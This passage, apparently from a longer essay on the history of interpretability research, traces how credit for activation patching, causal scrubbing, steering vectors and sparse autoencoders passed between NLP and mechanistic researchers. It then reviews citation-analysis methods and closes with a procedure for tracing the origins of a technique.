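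The paper by Meng's team cites Vig and colleagues and presents its method as a form of the same causal analysis, so its citations trace patching back to 2020. The mistake in the guide therefore doesn't mean that the team rediscovered patching. The credit was lost later, when Nanda summarised the field for newcomers. Credit for the preference formula in human-feedback training was lost in much the same way.

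A popular guide can strongly influence which papers later work cites. Someone who learns patching from it will probably cite ROME, in good faith, as the source of the method. If many people do so, a count of direct citations will make the technique appear to have begun in 2022. Following the references one step further would correct the date. Main path analysis, which looks for the links through which most citation chains run, might not help, because many chains will run through a paper that everyone cites as the origin.

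The guide shows how hard it had become to define "mechanistic" by method. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but he put ROME, which uses activation patching, in a different category. He said mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. This describes a community reasonably well but gives newcomers little help in deciding which older papers to read.

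### Causal scrubbing and the forgotten citation

The clearest evidence about what a missing reference means comes from a method related to patching. In the 2022 forum post *Causal Scrubbing*, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, proposed a way to test explanations of how a network works. The method swaps the network's activity between runs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. If the network then performs worse, the explanation must be wrong or incomplete.

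Causal scrubbing and Geiger's method both test an explanation of a network by copying activity from one run into another. Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged if the explanation is right, while Geiger's method also allows swaps that should change it. For example, suppose a network takes two numbers and answers "yes" if either is greater than 3, and the proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number and part B checks the second. When the network runs on (5, 2), it answers "yes" because of the 5. Copying in A's activity from a run on (8, 0) should not change the answer, because 8 is also greater than 3. Geiger's method could also copy that activity into a run on (1, 2), where the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

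The two methods are clearly similar, and Geiger's came first. In the post, Chan's team discussed related work, including Meng's noise-based method and another alignment group's research on "heuristic explanations", but not Geiger's papers. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a PDF version by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, says that "there hasn't been much work" on how well interpretations explain a model's behaviour. Anyone relying on the post's references would reasonably have concluded that Chan's team didn't know about the Stanford research.

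When a forum commenter suggested that the post might be another case of rediscovery, a team member replied that they had been "quite familiar" with Geiger's work before writing the post and considered that work "importantly different". The team member added that "we forgot to cite it" and that the coming paper would hopefully fix this. The team had received comments from many people, including Casper, but this informal review hadn't caught the omission.

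A reply like this is imperfect evidence, because researchers who had missed an important predecessor might find it less embarrassing to say they had forgotten the citation. But the team was also admitting a mistake, and had little to gain from inventing one. The team could also have learned about Geiger's work after designing the method but before writing the post. In that case they should still have cited it, but it would not count as an omitted influence because it didn't shape the design.

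One commenter called causal scrubbing and Geiger's method different implementations of "fundamentally the same idea", then partly withdrew this after learning more about how causal scrubbing works. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) later found, in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects. For example, causal scrubbing always accepts an "explanation" that claims every detail of every part matters, because this claim rules out all swaps and so can't fail. Geiger's method can reject it. But causal scrubbing treats each path through the network separately, so it can combine activity from more inputs at once and catch errors that Geiger's method would miss.

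Jenner and colleagues wrote that the researchers had developed these approaches "mostly independently". One of them, Garriga-Alonso, had worked on causal scrubbing, so this is partly the team's own account, though Geiger gave feedback on the comparison. The evidence suggests that Chan's team knew the earlier work, left it out by accident and added something of their own. A reader who saw only the missing citation could have taken it for ignorance or concealment.

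### Steering vectors and representation engineering

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. In one common version, a researcher averages the activity on examples that show a trait and subtracts the average on examples that don't:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The researcher then adds a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes. *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of course slides by Geiger, illustrates steering with a question about a sister's wedding that could be answered "Wonderful!" or "Horrible."

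The arithmetic behind steering vectors goes back at least to word embeddings. After 2013, NLP researchers became interested in sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which lands near "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe say that this reasoning left "clear marks" on steering vectors. They may be right, but they argue from resemblance and don't quote anyone who designed a steering method with word embeddings in mind. Averages and subtraction are so basic that two groups could easily combine them in the same way independently.

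The link between more recent papers is easier to check. Subramani and colleagues, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as earlier work, published on steering vectors in 2022. Turner and colleagues, from the alignment community, followed in 2023. They used the existing term and contrasted their method with earlier work that had learned steering vectors through training, whereas they computed theirs from pairs of prompts. They acknowledged the earlier work and explained their change, so this was neither a rediscovery nor an omission. The change was useful because the vectors took much less computation to produce.

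The best-known complaint concerns a different 2023 paper, which presented its methods as representation engineering. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP professor who helped found BlackboxNLP, called the paper "important work" on interpreting and controlling language models but said it failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that research included direct precedents and better baselines (the simpler methods against which researchers measure a new one).

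The point about baselines is more serious for users of the method. Omitting a precedent may lead readers to credit the wrong people, but omitting a better baseline may also lead them to overestimate the new method's performance. Still, Belinkov's post doesn't show why the authors left this research out. They could have missed it, or known it and thought it less relevant than Belinkov did. Saphra and Wiegreffe report no reply from them, so the complaint alone doesn't establish that this was rediscovery.

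Belinkov also tried to bring the groups together by urging mechanistic researchers to submit their papers to NLP conferences. BlackboxNLP invited some of them to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his side had made more effort with general machine learning conferences than with specialised NLP ones. One obstacle was the NLP conferences' policy on preprints, which they have since relaxed. The choice of conference matters for citations because NLP reviewers are the most likely to notice that a paper has left out NLP research. When the mechanistic group sent its papers elsewhere, it lost that check, even if nobody was avoiding it on purpose.

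### Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. They rewrite a network's activity, x, as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary, using as few patterns as possible:

x ≈ f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + f3 × d3 + ...

Each d is a pattern, and each f is the amount of it that is present. Training keeps two quantities small at the same time:

(error in reconstructing x)² + λ × (|f1| + |f2| + |f3| + ...)

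The second part penalises using many patterns, so most amounts end up at or near zero. A larger λ gives fewer active patterns and a less accurate reconstruction. If the method works, a person can recognise a single concept in the texts that activate a pattern.

In 2023, two groups from the mechanistic community applied sparse autoencoders to language models: an Anthropic team led by Trenton Bricken and a smaller group led by Hoagy Cunningham that included Lee Sharkey. Saphra and Wiegreffe reply that "sparse encoding is another longstanding interest" of NLP researchers and list seven papers from 2018 to 2023. The closest match is the earliest, from 2018, in which Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to turn word embeddings into representations that people could interpret more easily.

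The tool and its purpose both predate 2023, but that year's work applied the tool to different material. A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers for each word, while the activity inside a language model depends on the whole text. The word "bank" has the same embedding in sentences about rivers and loans, but it produces different activity inside the model. Making the method work on this activity was a real advance, even though both teams used small research models rather than the large ones that companies offer to the public.

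It is less clear whether the 2023 teams depended on the NLP papers. Casper told Filan that the people working on superposition had themselves pointed out its similarity to sparse coding, an older method of describing data with a few active elements. The NLP researchers and the mechanistic group could therefore both have drawn on sparse coding without reading each other's work. The papers' dates and similarities can't settle whether this happened, so someone would need to check which works each team cites when it explains its choice of method.

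The reason others took up sparse autoencoders is much clearer. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that Anthropic's results inspired a flurry of follow-up work, and cite eleven examples from 2024. Subramanian's team was the first to use sparse autoencoders to interpret language representations, but their 2018 paper had not prompted a comparable response among people who study large language models. However, Cunningham's group had similar results at about the same time as Anthropic, so the method would probably have spread without Anthropic's paper, though perhaps more slowly.

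### Citations across the divide since 2025

Reviews of the field now treat the dispute as part of its history. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the NLP researchers' complaints about rediscovery and the mechanistic researchers' reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. That reply defends the aims of the newer work more than the originality of its tools. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka take much of this account from Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it isn't independent evidence. *Unboxing the Black Box* also notes that many people now class probing as a mechanistic method, although it existed long before the term.

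A better test is whether mechanistic interpretability researchers now credit NLP when they introduce their methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a good paper to check because many of the field's best-known researchers contributed to it. It does better at crediting NLP for some methods than for others.

| Method | Whom Sharkey and colleagues credit when they introduce it | Earlier NLP work |
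| --- | --- | --- |
| Probing | NLP researchers | The same |
| Activation patching | Vig and Geiger (2020), with Meng and Chan (2022) | The same 2020 papers |
| Steering | Turner and Rimsky | Subramani (2022) |
| Sparse dictionaries | Work from 2021 onwards | Subramanian (2018) |

The paper corrects the record on patching and cites Geiger's work alongside causal scrubbing, whose authors had once forgotten to cite it. Its author list may explain why, since it includes Geiger, Casper and Nanda, as well as two members of the causal scrubbing team. This co-authorship shows that people from the two sides were working together, which is a bigger change than an extra citation. But because Geiger is a co-author, the reference to Geiger's 2020 paper doesn't show that the mechanistic group had started to read NLP research.

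NLP researchers have also taken more interest in mechanistic methods. An early version of Geiger's general theory, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), covered circuit-based explanations along with several academic methods. The later version, Geiger (2025), adds causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and steering, and presents them all in one mathematical language. Geiger shows how the methods are related mathematically, but this doesn't establish that any of them was derived from another, because the same relationships could hold even if their inventors had no contact.

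Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who has worked with Geiger, says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for language models. If he is right, the mechanistic community and researchers outside it have built on each other's results. Potts wrote the piece for a meeting of academic and company researchers that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised in August 2025.

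*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, traces the field's history back the furthest. It connects current methods to NLP and computer vision, and includes papers by Geoffrey Hinton (1986) and Jeffrey Elman (1991) that predate the field's name. This credits older researchers and helps newcomers who have only read work since 2020. But the people who developed mechanistic methods between 2020 and 2023 may not have used those papers. If later authors copy the survey's references, a citation network will connect Hinton's 1986 paper to sparse autoencoders whether or not anyone who built them had it in mind.

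## Reading citations in context and adding other records

If a paper on sparse autoencoders cited Hinton's 1986 paper, a reader could check the sentence containing the citation to see whether the authors took anything from Hinton's work. Reading references this way worked for the 45 in the 2017 paper on human preferences, but it would take far too long for thousands of papers, so computer scientists have tried to automate it, first with small classifiers and more recently with language models. These methods can filter out many courtesy citations, but they can't find an influence that the authors never mentioned, so a trace also needs evidence from outside the paper.

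### Classifying citations by purpose

Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, trained a classifier to identify important citations in NLP papers. They counted a citation as important if the later paper used or extended the earlier work, and as incidental if it only mentioned the work or compared results with it. An expert labelled 465 citations and judged 14.6% important. That is close to the 17.6% of references that authors in Teplitskiy's survey rated as a major influence, although the two studies covered different fields and asked different questions.

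The classifier found 90% of the important citations, and 65% of the citations it flagged were important. In a set of 1,000 citations with 146 important ones, it would flag about 202, including 71 unimportant ones, and miss 15 important ones. This is accurate enough to make a reading list but not to settle a dispute about one paper, because about a third of the flagged citations would be mistakes.

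The most useful single clue was how often the paper mentioned the earlier work in each section. It found 90% of the important citations with 37% precision (the share of flagged citations that were important). Similarity between the two papers' abstracts gave 14% precision, no better than chance.

Another clue was whether the two papers shared an author. This makes sense for predicting importance, because people often build on their own work, but it could bias a study of credit. A classifier that relies on it is more likely to rate a company team's citation as important when the team cites its own earlier paper than when it cites someone else's.

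Valenzuela and colleagues built their classifier into a literature search engine. Two of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI, whose search engine Semantic Scholar now flags some citations as "highly influential". The flag is easy to obtain for many papers, but it is an automated guess based on the text, not a report from the authors.

*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) separated citations that are essential for understanding a paper from those that only position it among other research, and applied this distinction to 134,127 citations from nearly forty years of NLP. Jurgens and colleagues published a later version of the work in 2018, which also produced a set of about 2,000 citations with six labels: background, motivation, uses, extends, comparison and future work. The motivation label is especially useful for tracing safety techniques,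 because a classifier limited to "important" and "incidental" would probably label works such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* incidental.

More labels also make the task harder. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open language models using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of correct cases found. The best model scored 78 when choosing among three purposes and 65 when choosing among the six from Jurgens's team. These models were small enough to run on a desktop computer, so today's best models would probably do better. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, also switched to language models after mixed success with older classifiers. It used three labels: background, uses and extends.

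Even accurate labels would miss some influences. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 184 lead authors about 207 recent computer science papers, asking which earlier papers had advanced each project or could have done so. Only 46% of the cited papers they credited with helping on a project's central question had a "uses" or "extends" label. Some labels may have been wrong, but the lead authors also credited papers for evidence that supported a direction, or for a limitation that made them try something else, and neither is a "use" in the ordinary sense.

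Kim and colleagues also found that authors had not cited 44% of the papers they credited on narrower questions. This figure doesn't measure how often authors fail to cite papers that influenced them, because the candidates included papers that a search tool had suggested, and authors could choose ones they had never seen during the project.

### Main path analysis

Main path analysis traces whole chains of citations, rather than classifying one citation at a time. Hummon and Doreian introduced it in 1989 in a study of how DNA theory developed, the same subject as Asimov's history. The method gives each citation link a weight, usually the number of chains that run through it, and picks the chain with the highest total weight.

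Take five papers, with arrows running from each cited paper to the paper that cites it:

A→C, B→C, A→D, C→D, C→E, D→E

A and B are the earliest papers, and E is the latest. Five paths lead from the earliest papers to E:

- A→C→E
- A→C→D→E
- A→D→E
- B→C→E
- B→C→D→E

The weight of a link is the number of these paths that use it. For large networks, a computer can calculate it without listing every path:

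weight of x→y = (number of paths from the earliest papers to x) × (number of paths from y to the latest papers)

Three paths reach D: A→D, A→C→D, and B→C→D. Paths end at E, which counts as one way to continue, so the weight of D→E is 3 × 1 = 3.

Now suppose that D's authors had left out their reference to C.

| Link | Weight with C→D | Weight without C→D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A→C | 2 | 1 |
| B→C | 2 | 1 |
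| A→D | 1 | 1 |
| C→D | 2 | None |
| C→E | 2 | 2 |
| D→E | 3 | 1 |

With the reference, A→C→D→E has a total weight of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. B→C→D→E ties with it, and every other path totals 4. Without the reference, three paths remain, and two of them use C→E. The main path becomes A→C→E or B→C→E, each with a total of 3, while A→D→E totals 2. One missing reference therefore removes D from the main path, even though E still cites D.

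A courtesy citation can cause the opposite error. If D's authors cited C only to please a reviewer, the second column would describe the real influences, and the citation would have wrongly put D on the main path.

Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, tested the method on artificial networks and more than twenty real ones. They found no advantage over looking for the longest chain of citations, and many other paths were nearly as good as the main one but ran through different papers. They recommend keeping every paper that lies on any of the longest chains. In the example, this keeps all five papers whether or not D cites C, so the missing reference doesn't exclude D. But because it keeps every paper here, it doesn't help identify which ones mattered. Only a larger network could show whether it can keep the important papers while leaving out others.

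Main paths can also preserve mistakes. *Cited References and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as Two Different Knowledge Representations* (2016) describes a main path that included a retracted paper. Other papers on the path had cited it 16 times, including 13 times in the years after the retraction. *Referenced Publication Year Spectroscopy (RPYS) and Algorithmic Historiography* (2016) says that one can expect a main path when a set of papers forms a self-contained field. AI safety is not self-contained, since human-feedback training drew on reinforcement learning and on a statistical formula from 1952. A history based on a network of only safety papers would therefore start too late.

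### Comparing citations with a survey

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) used citations and a survey to study how interpretability and analysis research had influenced NLP. The team started with every paper from the two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023. They then used Semantic Scholar to add the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, producing a network of 185,384 papers. A classifier assigned the added papers to subfields, and in two checks it correctly separated interpretability papers from others 78% and 88% of the time. The team also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

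Both sources suggested wide influence. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, and these papers were the second most central group in the network, after those on large language models. In the survey, 60% of respondents who worked on other subjects said interpretability had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can do. Only nine of the 138 said it did not affect their work.

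The two sources differed on how strong the influence was. Influential interpretability papers mostly received background citations. Twenty-eight of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield had no "highly influential" citation to any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most successful NLP work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

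The difference has at least two possible explanations. A paper that changes how someone thinks about language models may get only a brief mention in the introduction, so citations would understate its influence. People who like interpretability may also have been more willing to answer the survey, which would make its results too positive. The answers about the past partly support the second explanation. Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without interpretability findings, but that progress would still have been possible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did.

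The survey and the citation counts also gave different papers. Over a third of the papers that respondents named as influences analysed a model's internal representations, and almost a quarter introduced new interpretability methods. The most-cited papers were more often evaluations or general analyses of models. Respondents also named some blog posts and papers from venues the citation network did not cover. This gap in coverage may be the strongest reason to add a survey when studying the alignment community.

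Mosbach's team used Semantic Scholar's flag to find 456 papers outside interpretability that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. If the flag were no more precise than the 2015 classifier, about 160 of the 456 would be wrongly included. The flag may have improved since then, but a similar study of safety techniques should check a sample of flagged papers by hand.

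### What other records add

Other records can show that two groups were in contact, or that one of them had an idea first, even when neither cited the other.

| Record | What it can add | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgements | Names of people who gave advice, data or money | Authors thank people who only read a draft, and rarely explain what each person did |
| Author interviews | Motives, conversations, failed attempts and when authors found a source | People forget, and may want credit or want to avoid blame |
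| Staff moves | A route by which an idea could have travelled | Having worked somewhere does not show that a person used its ideas |
| Shared code | Direct evidence of reuse, sometimes with a date for each change | Companies keep code private, and teams may rewrite code or publish it all at once |
| Dated drafts and posts | The order of events, and which sources authors added later | An idea may be much older than its first public version |
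| Text similarity | Possible predecessors that nobody cited | Similar texts may be independent, and related ideas may use different words |

Acknowledgements are easy to collect, and they were used in the count of safety papers at machine learning conferences to find links to safety organisations. They are more useful for choosing whom to interview. For example, the acknowledgements in Stiennon's paper thank Geoffrey Irving but don't include what he said, so a researcher could ask him.

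Interviews work better with several authors than with one. In a small test on a single paper, Kim and colleagues compared the earlier papers that the lead author and co-authors chose as helpful. The co-authors picked only 43–60% of the lead author's choices, although 84–88% of their own picks were on the lead author's list. Their choices mostly overlapped, but each author remembered or valued only some of the helpful papers. One paper is too few to estimate a general rate, but an interviewer who spoke to only one of these authors could easily have missed real influences.

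Text similarity is best used to find candidates. In the same study, papers that authors had considered and rejected were at least as similar to the research question as those they credited. This agrees with the 2015 result on abstracts, where similarity was no better than chance.

Combining records can make weak evidence stronger. The earlier example of a forum post began with a 50% chance that the post had influenced a paper, and a missing citation lowered it to 41%. Suppose someone then discovers that one of the paper's authors had commented on the post before the project began. If this is four times as likely when the post influenced the paper as when it didn't, the odds go from 0.7 to 1 up to 2.8 to 1, and the probability becomes

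2.8 / (2.8 + 1) = 74%

The factor of four is invented, and anyone using it in practice would have to defend it. The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. A later interview in which the same author says the post was important adds new evidence, but a journalist's repetition of that interview does not.

### Lineages built by language models

Since 2025, several teams have used language models to construct histories of methods. In *Sci-Reasoning*, Liu, Harmon and Zhang (2026) had GPT-5 read 3,819 prominent machine learning papers and choose a handful of key predecessors for each. Their instructions included a question very close to the definition of dependence: "Without this prior work, would the current paper's core idea exist?" In a test on 77 papers for which the team had a list of correct answers, GPT-5 found 90% of the predecessors, though this figure does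 not penalize wrong choices.

The result looks less impressive compared with authors' own accounts. Kim and colleagues gave another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, each finished paper and its reference list. Its suggestions included only 32% of the papers that authors had credited on the central question. For 28% of the projects, it missed all of the most important papers. The two tests used different models and papers, and the number of guesses may also have differed, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But a model that reads a finished paper can see only how the authors chose to present their work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that published papers may leave out failed experiments, luck and outside influences.

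The instructions also affect who gets credit. Liu's team told GPT-5 to leave out foundational works that everyone cites. That rule removes many courtesy citations, but it might also remove the 1952 paper behind the preference formula.

*Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a much larger network from 1.03 million AI papers. A language model sorts each citation into one of seven types, four of which (extends, improves, replaces and adapts) count as lineage. For every link except background ones, the model must quote the citing paper, and a simple program discards the link if the quoted words aren't in that paper. This is a useful protection against invented evidence, but the model can still give a link the wrong label when the quotation is real.

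The team tested the network against histories of methods in 30 survey articles. The network contained 91% of the methods in the surveys, and it had some path from the earlier method to the later one for 90% of the relations between methods. A search program that traced particular lineages recovered 79% of the surveys' direct links, compared with 23% for the best simpler program. But survey authors can also forget sources. If a survey's history of interpretability began in 2021, a system could match it perfectly and still leave out the older NLP research. Cited works missing from the collection appear only as placeholders, so a trace would probably stop at a forum post.

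*LINEAGE* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses "lineage" in a different sense. It counts an earlier paper as an ancestor if the later paper uses its method as a baseline in an experiment. This is easy to check but a poor sign of dependence, because a baseline may be a rival method that the later work never drew on. *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (2025) classes citations made for comparison as incidental, as Valenzuela's team did.

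LINEAGE shows how hard it is to follow even these well-defined links. Given a description of a paper, the best of 19 search systems put only 32% of the related papers in its top 20. On average, the systems found 28% of papers one step away but less than 7% of those three steps away. The collection begins in 2018, so it can't include the 2017 paper on human preferences.

Another approach is to divide up the credit. Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, had language models estimate how much of a paper's contribution was original and how much came from each reference, and checked the estimates on 50 papers that people had annotated. Credit then passes along chains of citations. If a paper gives 30% of its credit to a second paper, and the second gives 50% of its own to a third, the third receives

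0.3 × 0.5 = 15%

of the first paper's credit. The shares for a paper and its references always add up to 100%. This keeps the accounts tidy but makes omissions worse, because an uncited forum post gets nothing and its share goes to the paper itself or to the works it does cite.

Tests of several other systems provide less evidence about where ideas came from. In *Idea Traces*, Snyder and Heer (2026) asked ten researchers to assess 110 ideas that their system had linked across papers, and the researchers found the links useful. *AutoReproduce* (2025) reports strong agreement between papers chosen by language models and references picked by experts, but the experts were looking for relevant and recent work. In *Graphs of Research*, Gao (2026) used networks of references to train a model to propose new ideas. A link between papers can be useful for all these purposes even if the later authors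 never knew of the earlier work.

### A procedure for tracing one technique

The following procedure uses automated tools to find leads, and people to judge them.

1. Choose one technique and the first paper or product known to have used it. Divide the technique into parts, because different parts may have different origins.
2. Write down the competing hypotheses, and decide what evidence would count against each one before looking at the references.
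3. List possible predecessors from universities, companies and forums, with equal effort for each. Include other fields, since about half of the papers that Kim's respondents credited came from outside their project's subject area.
4. Find the earliest dated version of each predecessor and of the technique itself.
5. Have two people independently label each reference as method, motive, comparison or background. A language model can do a first pass, but people should check all the method and motive labels and a sample of the others.
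6. Search for uncited links in acknowledgements, job histories, code and the authors' own earlier posts.
7. Interview several authors separately. Ask what influenced them before showing them the list of candidates, and ask when they first came across each one.
8. Look for substitutes, such as another team with nearly the same method, and for experiments that show whether the borrowed part made a difference.
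9. Remove the most doubtful links one at a time and see whether the conclusion changes.

The second step matters because almost any history can look convincing if its author collects only supporting evidence.

| Hypothesis | Finding that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| The team took the method from a university paper | Notes or code show the method working before anyone on the team had read the paper |
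| The team took the method from a forum post | The team's design is older than the post, or its details match a different source that the team was already using |
| The team developed the method independently | An early draft cites the earlier work, the code reuses part of it, or a team member had discussed it with its authors |
| Concern about advanced AI motivated the project | The original proposal gives other reasons, and work began before anyone with this concern joined |
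| Others would soon have developed the method anyway | Several capable groups had all the parts for years without combining them, or the groups that did combine them were following this team |

Some of these hypotheses can be true together. A team might take its method from a university and its motive from the alignment community, as the 2017 team seems to have done.

Sparse autoencoders would be a good technique to try this on, because it is unclear whether the teams that applied them to language models in 2023 drew on the 2018 NLP paper. If their early notes mention only the older literature on sparse coding, and the researchers remember finding the NLP paper while writing up, that would be evidence that they did not draw on it. A reference to it in an early draft would be evidence against independent discovery. The investigator would need to check the Anthropic team and Cunningham's group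 separately, since one could have known about the paper when the other did not.
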